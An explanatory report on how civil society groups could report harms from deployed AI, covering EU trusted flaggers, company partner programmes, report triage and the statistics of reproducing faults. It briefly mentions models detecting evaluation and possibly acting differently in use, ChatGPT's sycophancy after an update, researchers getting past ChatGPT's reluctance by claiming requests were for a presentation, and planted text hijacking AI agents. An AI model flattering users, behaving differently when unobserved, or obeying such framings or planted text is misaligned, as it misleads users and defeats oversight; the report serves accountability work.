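# Formal Roles for Civil Society Watchdogs in Monitoring Deployed AI Behavior

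## Reporting harm from AI systems already in use: the background

Civil society organisations are charities, helplines, rights groups, research institutes and other bodies that don't belong to a company or a government. Some of them watch how AI systems treat the public and report the harm they find to the companies responsible. By default, their reports join the same queue as any other user's complaint. With a formal watchdog role, some organisations would have their reports read first, which raises the questions of whether any should have that priority and who should choose them.

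Most of the experience comes from social media. For years, platforms (services that host users' posts) have kept priority channels, through which they review some reporters' submissions before others'. A company may choose an organisation for its channel, which makes it a partner organisation, or a public authority may check the organisation and grant it the status, which makes it an accredited organisation. In the European Union, national regulators accredit trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU law on online intermediaries such as platforms and search engines. Who chooses the organisation matters because a watchdog can come to serve the body it watches through money, access or habit, which is known as capture. A company can withdraw the access it gives, and a government may prefer organisations whose views it shares.

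### Deployed systems and what testing misses

A deployed AI system is a model and the product around it, in use by the public. The developer, the company that builds and runs the model, puts it in an app, adds instructions and filters, and sometimes gives it a memory of earlier conversations, all of which affect what a user sees. For its *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI as consumer products and not just as models. The group identifies three layers of safety, only one of which comes from the model's own training.

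A single model can also appear in several products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 channels for reporting AI problems, gives the example of Claude, which people use through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. A fault that one user encounters may be absent from the version another user has.

Developers test their systems before release and catch many problems, but these tests take place under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons why such testing falls short. The same input can produce different outputs, so a system that passes a test may still fail on the same input later. Real users also interact with a system in far more ways than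 testers can try. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

Testers must also guess what people will do with the product. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, generally covers harms the provider had already thought of, according to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025). Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that after release people adapt to a system's outputs and find new uses for it. They cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which was used in ways its makers had not intended.

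Updates to an AI system can also introduce new problems. In 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's training and made the chatbot sycophantic, or too ready to agree with its users. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the company's explanation that it had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because users sometimes reward agreeable answers, a large number of ratings is a poor substitute for a report that explains what went wrong.

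A developer may also fail to see a harm because nobody there is looking for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that while some users were having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A crisis helpline might hear of such cases sooner, but outsiders can miss harms too, because people who do not yet realise that a system has harmed them will not call anyone.

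### The five steps of a report

Reports about online harm come in two main forms: notices that a specific item of online content is illegal, and flaw reports that an AI system behaves in an unsafe or unintended way, whether or not the behaviour has hurt anyone yet. An incident occurs when the behaviour causes harm or nearly does. Longpre and colleagues define incidents more narrowly, counting only events that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

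Either kind of report goes through five steps: finding, submission, triage, decision and remedy. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, tracked 20 reports through these steps as far as an outsider can, and published the results as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

To find harmful answers, CCDH's researchers opened a ChatGPT account in the name of Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. To get past the chatbot's reluctance, they sometimes wrote that a request was for a presentation. They then picked out the 20 answers they judged most harmful. Companies can help outside organisations find harm by giving them better tools or deeper access. Google, for instance, offers qualifying partners free software for detecting child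 abuse imagery.

*Submission.* The researchers sent the 20 answers to OpenAI one at a time through its web form the next day. Users can also report from inside a conversation by tapping the thumbs-down under a message and selecting "Safety or Legal concern". Many of the AI researchers whom Shayne Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had reporting channels. Longpre complained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people reporting a problem often resort to a private email that gets lost inside the company or a public post meant to shame it. A dedicated address or form for chosen organisations removes this obstacle only for them.

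*Triage.* A person or program at the company sorts incoming reports by urgency and sends each to the people who can deal with it. If an organisation's reports have priority, it takes effect at this stage. Staff time is the scarce resource. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. That group read users' conversations, not outside reports, so its backlog is only indirect evidence about report queues. Still, if a company moves one organisation's reports forward without adding reviewers, other people's reports wait longer.

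*Decision.* The company judges whether the report is right and whether it calls for action. Strictly, response time runs from submission to this point. The judgement depends heavily on the standard the company applies. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration across groups, meaning that a given score means the same thing for each group. Analysts can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and moving a report up the queue does not resolve their disagreement.

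Companies also set their own thresholds for action. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account months earlier, and staff had banned it without telling the police because the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since said it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. Caio Machado of The Future Society, a civil society organisation that works on AI governance, argues in CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) that the case shows how much depends on each company's discretion. Nobody outside OpenAI had filed a report, but OpenAI would have had the same discretion over how to act on one.

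*Remedy* is whatever the company changes as a result. A platform can delete a post, but a developer may have to add a filter, alter the product or retrain the model, and the person who reported the fault may be unable to tell whether it did any of these. In the two weeks that CCDH watched Mimi's inbox, OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after submission. The reply did not identify the report it answered, and it contained no decision or remedy, so seven days is the time to a first reply, not a response time in the strict sense. The test covered one account at one company, and OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without writing back.

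### Reporters, auditors, regulators and whistleblowers

Four kinds of people bring AI harm to light, and an argument about one kind often turns into an argument about another. One kind, the reporter, is outside the company, chooses its own subjects and tells the company or an authority what it has found. It has no contract with the developer and no power to give the developer orders. Vadlamani and colleagues class the access of outside researchers and civil society as "black-box", meaning that they type something in, read what comes out and infer the rest.

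An auditor that the developer brings in can see more, including a model's documentation and how the developer evaluates the model, under controlled access. In return, the auditor works within terms agreed with the developer, which may exclude the problem a helpline is worried about.

A charity can ask an AI company to change its product but, unlike a regulator, cannot compel it to answer. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent notices to companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. One of these companies, Chub AI, withdrew its service from Australia. Another, Character.AI, reported that it had introduced or was planning age checks and limits on open-ended chat.

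A whistleblower works or has worked inside the company and discloses what outsiders cannot see. A former Google employee filed a confidential federal complaint alleging that the company broke its own policies in 2024 by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage with AI. The complaint included internal documents, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). Someone in that position needs protection from retaliation far more than priority handling of their submissions.

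Priority channels concern only the reporter. However, the role depends on what a body does, not what kind of organization it is. The Central Bank of Ireland, a public authority, is a trusted flagger for scams and fraud, and in that role it reports to platforms just as any charity on the list does.

### Recognition, priority and a right to an answer

A formal role can give a reporter three separate things: recognition as a competent organisation, priority in the queue, and a right to be told what came of a report. Existing schemes combine these differently.

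Google's *View our partner programmes* describes its Priority Flagger Programme, which offers a dedicated reporting channel and earlier review to organisations the company considers suitable, including government agencies. Participants can generally expect discussion and feedback about content policies, but they have no enforceable right to hear about each report. Google applies the same standards to their flags as to those of ordinary users, so they have no advantage once review begins.

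A Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country has appointed for the DSA, recognizes trusted flaggers, and the law requires platforms to give trusted flaggers' notices priority. But platforms alone decide what to do about a notice, as the European Commission explains in *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

Under the United Kingdom's quite different system, eligible organisations have been able since 1 January 2026 to bring a "super-complaint" to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about features or conduct of online services that create a material risk of significant harm. According to Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026), the regulator will rule on eligibility within 30 days and usually respond to an admissible complaint within 90. The organisation gains recognition and an answer from Ofcom, but its complaint does not enter any company's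 queue. Ofcom cannot investigate individual complaints or tell a service to remove a particular item.

A right to an answer need not depend on special status. Article 16 of the DSA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a hosting service to confirm receipt of a notice from anyone who leaves electronic contact details, and later to tell that person its decision and the possibilities for redress. It must do both "without undue delay", which does not specify a number of days. An organisation that has priority but no such right could have its reports read quickly and never learn what the company concluded.

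### Organisations that do this work now

Child-protection helplines are among the most established reporters of harm. Rat auf Draht, in Austria, has been a trusted flagger for violations of the protection of minors since June 2024. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, gained the status a year later for scams, illegal products, misleading consumer information and data protection breaches. For both organisations, the status covers illegal content on platforms and gives no general priority to reports about how a chatbot behaves. Some consumer groups have sought to address chatbots through legislation. In early 2026, the Consumer Federation of America drafted a model chatbot law with EPIC, a US privacy group, and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group.

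Institutes that study hate and extremism do related work, and CCDH resembles them. Its staff research online harms, propose policy and press governments to enforce it, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety initiative. Watchdogs commonly combine research and advocacy, so a company may receive a flaw report from an organisation that is also campaigning against it.

Incident trackers collect cases but don't pursue them individually. The AI Incident Database accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any AI system and publishes them. Longpre and colleagues found that it had no arrangement for coordinating reports with other organisations, so anyone who wants the developer to fix a fault also has to contact the developer.

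## How organisations gain privileged status: company selection and public accreditation

According to van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, priority channels on social media began as a voluntary effort by platforms to bring civil society's expertise into content moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay up. The organisations wanted certain material removed, and the companies wanted to avoid putting off users or advertisers. The European Union encouraged such arrangements in a 2016 code of conduct on hate speech and a 2022 code on disinformation, but companies still chose which organisations to admit.

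### Programmes that companies run

Google's Priority Flagger Programme, which covers YouTube, has been one of these voluntary arrangements since it began. Google can remove members under certain conditions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Services Act*. The programme is open to organisations with expertise in any area covered by YouTube's policies, such as suicide prevention or extremist propaganda.

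Meta's equivalent, the Trusted Partner programme, covers Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023) reports more than 400 partners in 113 countries, including charities, humanitarian agencies, human rights defenders and researchers. Some are local, such as Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan, and others, such as Internews, work internationally. Besides reporting posts, partners comment on Meta's content policies and their enforcement, and Meta consults them about whether a false claim could set off violence in a particular place.

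Meta looks for partners with experience in monitoring social media, an interest in learning about its content policies and a commitment to keeping online communities safe. Its criteria do not include independence from Meta. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Meta had judged interest and commitment fairly, since almost any applicant could claim both.

There are many smaller programmes. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), published in May, drew on desk research and interviews. It identified 47 voluntary schemes, as Radel-Cormann (2026) reports for the European Audiovisual Observatory in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society organisations 12 and governmental organisations four. Snapchat and JeuxVideo.com each have one. The schemes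 most often covered intellectual property, the protection of minors and online violence, including violence against women.

The people running these schemes often chose members by reputation. This is quick and may work well enough when a company already knows which hotlines send accurate reports, but a new organisation, or one in a country the company pays little attention to, has no reputation to rely on.

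The privileges of membership also vary between platforms. Van de Kerkhof found that they ranged from a dedicated portal or a named employee who takes complaints to an advisory role in writing the platform's rules. Companies need not disclose which organisations have these privileges. Van de Kerkhof cites an argument by the legal scholars Naomi Appelman and Paddy Leerssen that platforms talk readily about the charities they work with and much less about governments and copyright owners, who are less popular. If the public doesn't know which organisations have access, it cannot examine their funding or independence. A company may also decide to have no programme, as he noted of X.

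### Applying for accreditation

Article 22 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets any entity, but not individuals, apply for trusted-flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator of its home country. In the version published by the Council of the EU, the law's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) give examples of suitable applicants: hotlines for child sexual abuse material, organisations that report racist content, and police units that look for terrorist content.

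An applicant has to meet three conditions:

- It has particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content.
- It is independent of every provider of online platforms.
- It submits notices diligently, accurately and objectively.

The wording is short, and each national regulator has had to turn it into a checklist. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets out its own in the *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document* (2024). To prove expertise, an applicant explains how it appoints the people who will flag content, describes their qualifications and supplies any published record of earlier work.

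Proving independence requires more documents. The regulator asks for details of the outside interests of every member, shareholder and director, along with conflict-of-interest rules, audited accounts and copies of funding agreements. A director must also swear that no funder has attached conditions that would affect the organisation's decisions. Platform funding does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but the applicant must disclose it.

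As evidence of diligence, accuracy and objectivity, the regulator asks for written procedures for finding and reporting content, and for policies on corrections and complaints. An applicant that has already flagged content for platforms can add reports or letters of recommendation from them. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in its FAQ *Trusted Flaggers* (2025) that experience of the companies' older programmes is desirable but not essential. An organisation that a company once picked by reputation can therefore use that history as evidence, while a newcomer needs other proof.

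Van de Kerkhof has a related worry about objectivity. Applicants generally demonstrate objectivity with a record of successful notices, but platforms have little interest in disputing notices from a trusted organisation, so a high success rate may mean only that the notices went unchallenged. He also considers the criteria loose enough for each country's regulator to interpret them in light of national preferences.

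Coimisiún na Meán aims to decide within three to four months of receiving a complete application, and gives written reasons whether it accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it publishes the award and notifies the Commission, which adds the organisation to a public database. From then on, the status is valid across the EU on every platform that Article 22 covers. Status awarded in Ireland lasts three years, after which the regulator reviews it, although the DSA sets no maximum term.

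Under Article 22, a regulator "shall" award trusted flagger status to an applicant that meets the conditions, which sounds like an entitlement. The recitals, however, call for a limit on the overall number of trusted flaggers, because priority loses its value if too many organisations have it. They encourage industry associations to apply on behalf of their members, which would keep the number down. Coimisiún na Meán deals with this conflict by reserving the right to stop taking applications for a while, so a well-qualified organisation could apply too late.

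### A limited field

Accreditation covers only the fields the regulator has approved. Applicants choose from an indicative list of fields, such as animal offences, counterfeit goods, hate speech, scams and incitement to self-harm, which national regulators drew up with the Commission. An organisation can claim several fields if it proves its expertise in each, and can apply again later to add another.

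The European Commission's database lists accredited organisations from varied fields. The French branch of the International Fund for Animal Welfare reports on animal welfare, Estonia's banking association covers scams and fraud among other things, and a Finnish copyright body, accredited in March 2024, reports infringements of intellectual property. If the copyright body found a fraudulent investment advertisement, it could still report it, but only through the ordinary form and without priority.

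National law also limits what trusted flaggers can report. A flagger has its status throughout the EU, but can report content in a given country only if the content is illegal there. Van de Kerkhof points out that this leaves the flagger, and then the platform, to work out which country's law applies to a post visible across the EU.

### Priority without a guaranteed result

Platforms must decide on a trusted flagger's notices "without undue delay", the same open-ended phrase that Article 16 uses for answering ordinary notices. According to the DSA's recitals, trusted flaggers' notices are expected to take less time than ordinary ones because experts have prepared them, though the time may vary with the type of content and the quality of the notice.

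The platform still decides whether to remove the content. Coimisiún na Meán describes the status as a fast track to the platform's review, with no guarantee of removal.

Critics fear that platforms will defer to trusted flaggers and remove whatever they report without proper review. The evidence van de Kerkhof collected is mixed and predates Article 22. Germany's former law on social networks created complaint bodies, expert organisations that forwarded complaints to platforms. An evaluation by Eifert and colleagues found that platforms removed content in 18% of those cases, compared with 14% for complaints from individuals. Such a small gap does not look like deference, and the complaint bodies' expertise alone might explain it.

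For copyright, by contrast, Urban and colleagues found in 2017 that notices sent through privileged channels led to removal significantly more often, and that platforms often removed the material without much review. Pirated films and counterfeit goods are usually easier to recognise than illegal speech, so a high removal rate is less alarming for them than for political posts. But the finding shows that a platform's right to decide is a safeguard only if the platform reviews the material before removing it.

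People whose posts are removed can complain to the platform and then go to an out-of-court dispute body or a court. But they may not find out that a trusted flagger was involved, because the DSA doesn't require the platform to tell them. They also can't easily contest the organisation's status. Whether anyone outside the process can appeal against an accreditation depends on the administrative law of the country that granted it, and only that country's regulator can revoke it. A user in Portugal who objects to a flagger accredited in Finland therefore depends on Finnish law and the Finnish regulator.

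### Annual reports, suspension and revocation

Every trusted flagger must publish a report at least once a year giving the number of its notices by company, type of content and action the company took. Coimisiún na Meán also expects the organisation to explain how it stays independent of platforms. A regulator can use the reports to see whether an organisation is straying outside its field and whether a platform is neglecting the notices it receives.

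Action against an unreliable flagger usually starts with a platform. If a platform has information that an organisation has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must send that information to the regulator that accredited the organisation, with an explanation and supporting documents. Some of the information may come from users' successful complaints against removals. The regulator then considers whether there are legitimate reasons to open an investigation. If it opens one, it must suspend the organisation's status until the investigation ends.

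Suspension therefore comes before any finding of fault. This protects users from a careless flagger, but a platform's complaint can also cause an organisation to lose its priority for as long as the inquiry lasts. Article 22 requires the regulator to investigate "without undue delay", the same undefined phrase that applies to platforms. The regulator's preliminary check is the main protection against complaints that companies make for their own convenience.

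Revocation has a higher threshold. The regulator may act on its own initiative or on information from anyone, including a platform, but it must investigate and find that the organisation no longer meets the three conditions. It must also let the organisation respond to the findings before revoking the status.

Van de Kerkhof reads Article 23 of the DSA as also allowing platforms themselves to suspend the flagging privileges of anyone, including trusted flaggers, who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices. Under the recitals, a notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see, without any real analysis, that it was baseless. An organisation that made arguable mistakes about hate speech law would therefore be unlikely to be suspended for them.

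### Ninety trusted flaggers and a draft rulebook

Accreditation started slowly, with 16 trusted flaggers in January 2025 by Van de Kerkhof's count. By 6 November 2026 there were 90, in 22 of the EU's 27 member states, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders, private anti-piracy firms and a few public bodies. The status is therefore not limited to civil society, and some holders have a commercial interest in what they report.

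Trusted flaggers submit around 0.1% of all notices that very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) receive, according to a Commission figure quoted by Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group. Reviewing these notices first can therefore hardly delay the others, unless trusted flaggers' notices take far longer to review. Many smaller platforms have received very few such notices or none, according to BVDW (2026), an association of Germany's digital industry.

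The 0.1% figure comes from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 29 May 2026 to make national practice more consistent. The Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026). The guidelines were still a draft on 18 November, when Jahangir wrote about them. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 22 authoritatively, but BVDW expects regulators and auditors to treat the guidelines as a benchmark.

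The Commission wants less bureaucracy in accreditation. It advises regulators to use a common application form, judge each case individually, and ask for no more evidence than they need. Euroconsumers welcomes this and also wants regulators to give credit for checks that an organisation has already passed, for instance when a country has recognised it as fit to bring collective lawsuits for consumers.

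Commercial applicants are more contentious. The draft confirms that private companies and intellectual property owners can become trusted flaggers, but the Commission recommends scrutinising them more closely, as Brandstätter (2026) reported for the news service MLex. BVDW objects that Article 22 does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit applicants, and argues that regulators should look at the quality of an applicant's notices instead. The text of the law supports BVDW, but a firm that clients pay to get content removed has a reason to report too much, and the objectivity requirement gives a regulator grounds to ask how the firm guards against that.

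The draft guidelines would let trusted flaggers keep their status indefinitely. The Global Network Initiative, which works on freedom of expression, warns in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* that an organisation could change its funding or purpose, or fall dormant, and keep its access. It proposes that flaggers re-apply periodically and meet minimum performance standards, with those tied to governments re-applying every two years. Ireland's three-year term already partly does this. However, frequent renewal would add paperwork, which would burden small organisations most.

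Revocation is less disputed. The draft repeats the requirements for an investigation and a chance to respond. Euroconsumers asks the Commission to also require regulators to disclose their findings in enough detail, allow reasonable time for a reply, and treat a first lapse differently from repeated failures.

BVDW notes that nobody has to tell platforms when a regulator accredits, suspends or expels an organisation, so platforms have to keep checking the database. The draft also leaves open whether their duty to give priority begins with the regulator's decision or with the database entry. BVDW prefers the entry because platforms can verify it. Under that rule, an organisation might hold the status for a time before it could use it.

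### What accreditation costs an organisation

The best account of how this works from the inside is *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026). In October 2025 the researchers wrote to all 46 organisations then on the public list. Seven agreed to take part, and the researchers interviewed eight of their staff for about an hour each. They also studied the organisations' websites and held a 90-minute online workshop where people from five of the seven compared experiences. The interviewees had asked for such a meeting because they wanted to know how others were coping.

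One organisation reported that its accreditation had taken six to seven months and that several people had spent more than 200 hours on it in total. Two others also reported that it took several months. These figures may be consistent with the three to four months that Coimisiún na Meán aims for, because the Irish regulator starts counting only when the file is complete, and much of an applicant's effort goes into completing it. Requirements also differ between countries. Workshop participants found that some regulators had demanded more proof of legal expertise than others.

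The status comes with no new funding. One interviewee described the work as an unbudgeted task added to existing duties, and at another organisation whoever had time did the flagging. Staff collect screenshots and links before submitting a notice, then log when the platform confirms receipt, watch for a decision and record it for the annual report. One interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied because they would receive no compensation.

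The cost affects which organisations gain privileged status. A trade association can spread it among its members, and a large charity may already employ a lawyer. A small group that speaks for people with few other advocates may have no lawyer and no one to share the cost with. Sekwenz and colleagues worry that these people will stay unrepresented while the public assumes the DSA has taken care of them.

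Trusted flaggers also ran into obstacles on the platforms. One flagger could report at most 10 links at a time on one platform, through a page that stayed open for an hour before it had to request access again. Another said that Meta accepted only 20 links per submission, whereas the flagger had once been able to email a whole report. Some put additional links in a free-text box but feared that the platform's records would not capture them. One platform asked for a personal phone number to set up an account, which an organisation's staff could not reasonably give.

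Interviewees disagreed about the reasons. One believed that platforms made the work difficult on purpose, because removing content costs them revenue. Another, whose organisation reports product and consumer violations, said its success rate was very high and that some platforms' own policies were useful where EU law had gaps. She attributed the success partly to her subject, since intellectual property infringements are easier to judge than political content.

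The researchers also showed interviewees figures from the DSA's public database of moderation decisions, where platforms must record what content they remove or restrict and why. Several interviewees could not recognise their own work in it. One had sent dozens of notices and thought that fewer than ten had made it into the database.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since the database holds decisions to restrict content and a notice that the platform rejected would not appear in it. Some interviewees suspected instead that platforms treat notices of illegal content as questions about their own terms of service. One recalled reporting posts under specific laws and being told that they did not violate the platform's terms. If platforms do this often, the database understates what trusted flaggers contribute, and a regulator that relied on it would misjudge both the flaggers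 and the platforms.

Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often, but they base this on what trusted flaggers told them. They interviewed no platforms or regulators, so nobody in the study could explain the limits on links or the missing notices. The sample is small, and organisations with grievances may have been more likely to reply to the single invitation. The figure of 200 hours comes from one organisation. Many participants were new to the role, and some of their difficulties may ease as they establish routines. The lack of funding is less likely to ease, because Article 22 provides none.

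### Who can admit, refuse and expel

A company can admit anyone it likes to its own programme, including individuals, without a formal procedure. This makes company selection fast and flexible, but an organisation the company finds tiresome may never be admitted, however accurate its reports are. Such an organisation can seek accreditation instead. Once a regulator approves it, every platform within the scope of Article 22 must give its notices priority, including platforms that rejected it or never ran a programme.

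Company selection and public accreditation also differ when an application fails. A company running a voluntary programme can reject an applicant for its own reasons, while a regulator must assess the applicant against criteria set out in law. In Ireland, the regulator must also explain the result in writing, so a rejected organisation learns what to fix before it applies again.

Expulsion matters most for a watchdog that criticises the companies it reports to. A company can end a partnership under its own terms, so a partner that depends on the access has a reason to keep its criticism mild. A company cannot expel a trusted flagger itself. It must send its evidence to the regulator, which decides whether to investigate and hears the organisation before revoking its status. A hostile platform can still make the role less useful by filing complaints in the hope of a suspension, or by offering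 a reporting form so awkward that a short-staffed organisation sends fewer notices.

Accreditation has a weak point of its own, since the loose wording of the criteria would give a partisan regulator plenty of room.

The DSA lets platforms keep their voluntary programmes, and an organisation can belong to one while also holding trusted-flagger status. Amazon, Facebook and Instagram have said they will add newly accredited organisations to their existing systems, according to van de Kerkhof. The portals for voluntary programmes usually accept reports of content that breaks the platform's own rules as well as content that breaks the law, whereas Article 22 gives priority only to notices of illegal content.

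That breadth matters for AI because a flaw report may concern behaviour that is dangerous but legal. A developer could start a programme for such reports at any time and change its terms later. A regulator would need a law that empowered it to accredit reporters and required developers to prioritise their reports.

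## What a report about a model has to show

When a trusted flagger reports a post as illegal, the notice includes a link to the post. The platform's moderator opens the link, sees the same words the flagger saw, decides whether they break the law, and can delete them.

A chatbot's answer is harder to report. The user can send a transcript, but it records only one answer, and the same question may get a harmless one the next time. Nobody else may have seen the harmful answer. The developer has to change the system to protect the next person who asks, since deleting the conversation would not help them. That change can also alter answers that nobody complained about.

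A useful report about a model describes what the system does under given conditions and how often, because a problem may not be confined to one answer. OpenAI had no single answer to take down when its April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users complained online and that the company rolled back the whole update about a week after releasing it.

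### How many times to ask

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain question in 2% of fresh conversations. If a tester asks the question in 50 fresh conversations and the results are independent, the chance that every answer is harmless is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The tester therefore has about a 64% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once.

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, the chance of missing it in all n runs is 0.98^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs 149 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3). A fault that appears in one run out of 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 runs.

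An honest reporter and an honest developer can therefore disagree. An employee who tries the question ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing the 2% fault, and will probably conclude that nothing is wrong. But if 100,000 people ask the question, about 2,000 will get the harmful answer.

A screenshot of a harmful answer proves that a model can produce it, but gives almost no evidence of how often it does. Even if 2 of 100 runs produce harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 7%. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports about a system's outputs include figures on how often the bad ones appear. An outside organisation therefore needs to record the harmless answers as well as the harmful ones.

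A developer can also set the required rate too high. OpenAI (2026) runs a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting certain risks. One category covers text that an attacker plants to hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. Reports in this category qualify only if the hijacking works at least 50% of the time, a rule OpenAI does not apply to its other categories. The rule may be a reasonable way to ration rewards, but it would be a poor way to decide which reports deserve attention, since an attack that works 2% of the time would still hijack about 20 of every 1,000 agents that encountered it.

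### When the developer cannot reproduce the fault

A developer might fail to reproduce a fault because it made too few runs, or because the system has changed since the user saw the fault. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that most consumer models run on the company's own servers, where users cannot see which version they are using. Once the company fixes a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it. When a developer cannot reproduce a reported fault, the reporter may have been right and the developer may have already fixed it.

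The developer may also be testing a different configuration from the one the reporter used. In August 2024, 495 hackers at the DEF CON security conference looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the judges discovered while processing the reports that WildGuard, the filter around the model, had a more permissive setting than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. The participants could not see this setting, and many of their reports reflected it directly or indirectly.

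A reporter who asks a model the same question 1,000 times and submits only the three worst answers can make a rare error look routine. The DEF CON organisers guarded against this by logging every prompt and output, and their spot checks found several submissions whose arguments did not match the data. A helpline or rights group can keep a similar log on its own computers, also recording the time, the product, the account settings and the version if the product displays it.

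The developer has evidence that outsiders lack. If the developer has kept the original conversation, it can confirm what the system produced, even if the answer never appears again. If it relies on new tests instead, the result means little unless it discloses how many runs it did and on which version. On the version the user saw, 149 harmless runs would be good evidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 2%, but ten would not.

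### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Reporting forms often accept only certain kinds of problem, so how a reporter labels a problem can determine who reads the report. OpenAI, for instance, has had separate forms for vulnerabilities and for harmful content.

The software security field defines a vulnerability, for its public catalogue, as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues found this too narrow for AI, because a biased model can harm people without an attacker. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

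That definition also has a weakness, because a model whose developer promises little will have few flaws under it. Cattell and colleagues note that the French company Mistral published only sparse documentation for a model that it expected others to build on. They propose that once a use becomes common, the developer should have to accept reports about it, even if the documentation never mentioned it. Longpre and colleagues also count behaviour that allows a breach of an "explicit or implicit policy". This covers more harm, but leaves room to argue over what a developer has implied.

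A flaw is a lasting condition of the system, whereas an incident is an event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus in the AI field on how to define an incident as of July 2025.

The amount of evidence a report needs depends on the harm. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong date for an election, the error is an incident if the voter misses the election and a near miss if the voter checks the date in time. It is not a vulnerability, because nobody has exploited a weakness. Whether it is also a flaw is less clear, because people expect language models to make some mistakes. McGregor and colleagues raise the same doubt about lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had invented. Those citations could reflect the model's known error rate or a deeper problem.

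A voting rights group could easily answer that question for the election date. The right date is public, so its staff could ask the chatbot for it repeatedly, in several wordings, and count the errors. If the errors clustered around one region or type of election, the group would have evidence of a systematic fault that the developer could correct.

Bias is much harder to demonstrate. A system that screens job applications might recommend 50% of men for interview but only 47% of equally qualified women. No single rejection would look wrong. A tester would need about 4,350 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. The pattern is a flaw if the developer has explicitly or implicitly promised fair treatment. It is not a vulnerability, and it fits awkwardly into an incident database because the harm is spread over thousands of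 decisions.

Dai and colleagues propose that an organisation gather reports from many people about one system and look for patterns over time. In one hypothetical example, a non-profit collects complaints from a bank's loan applicants and finds that the bank's algorithm refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. The US system for reporting side effects of vaccines similarly compares how often people report a condition with how often it normally occurs. Civil society organisations are well placed to collect such reports, since no single applicant could see the pattern.

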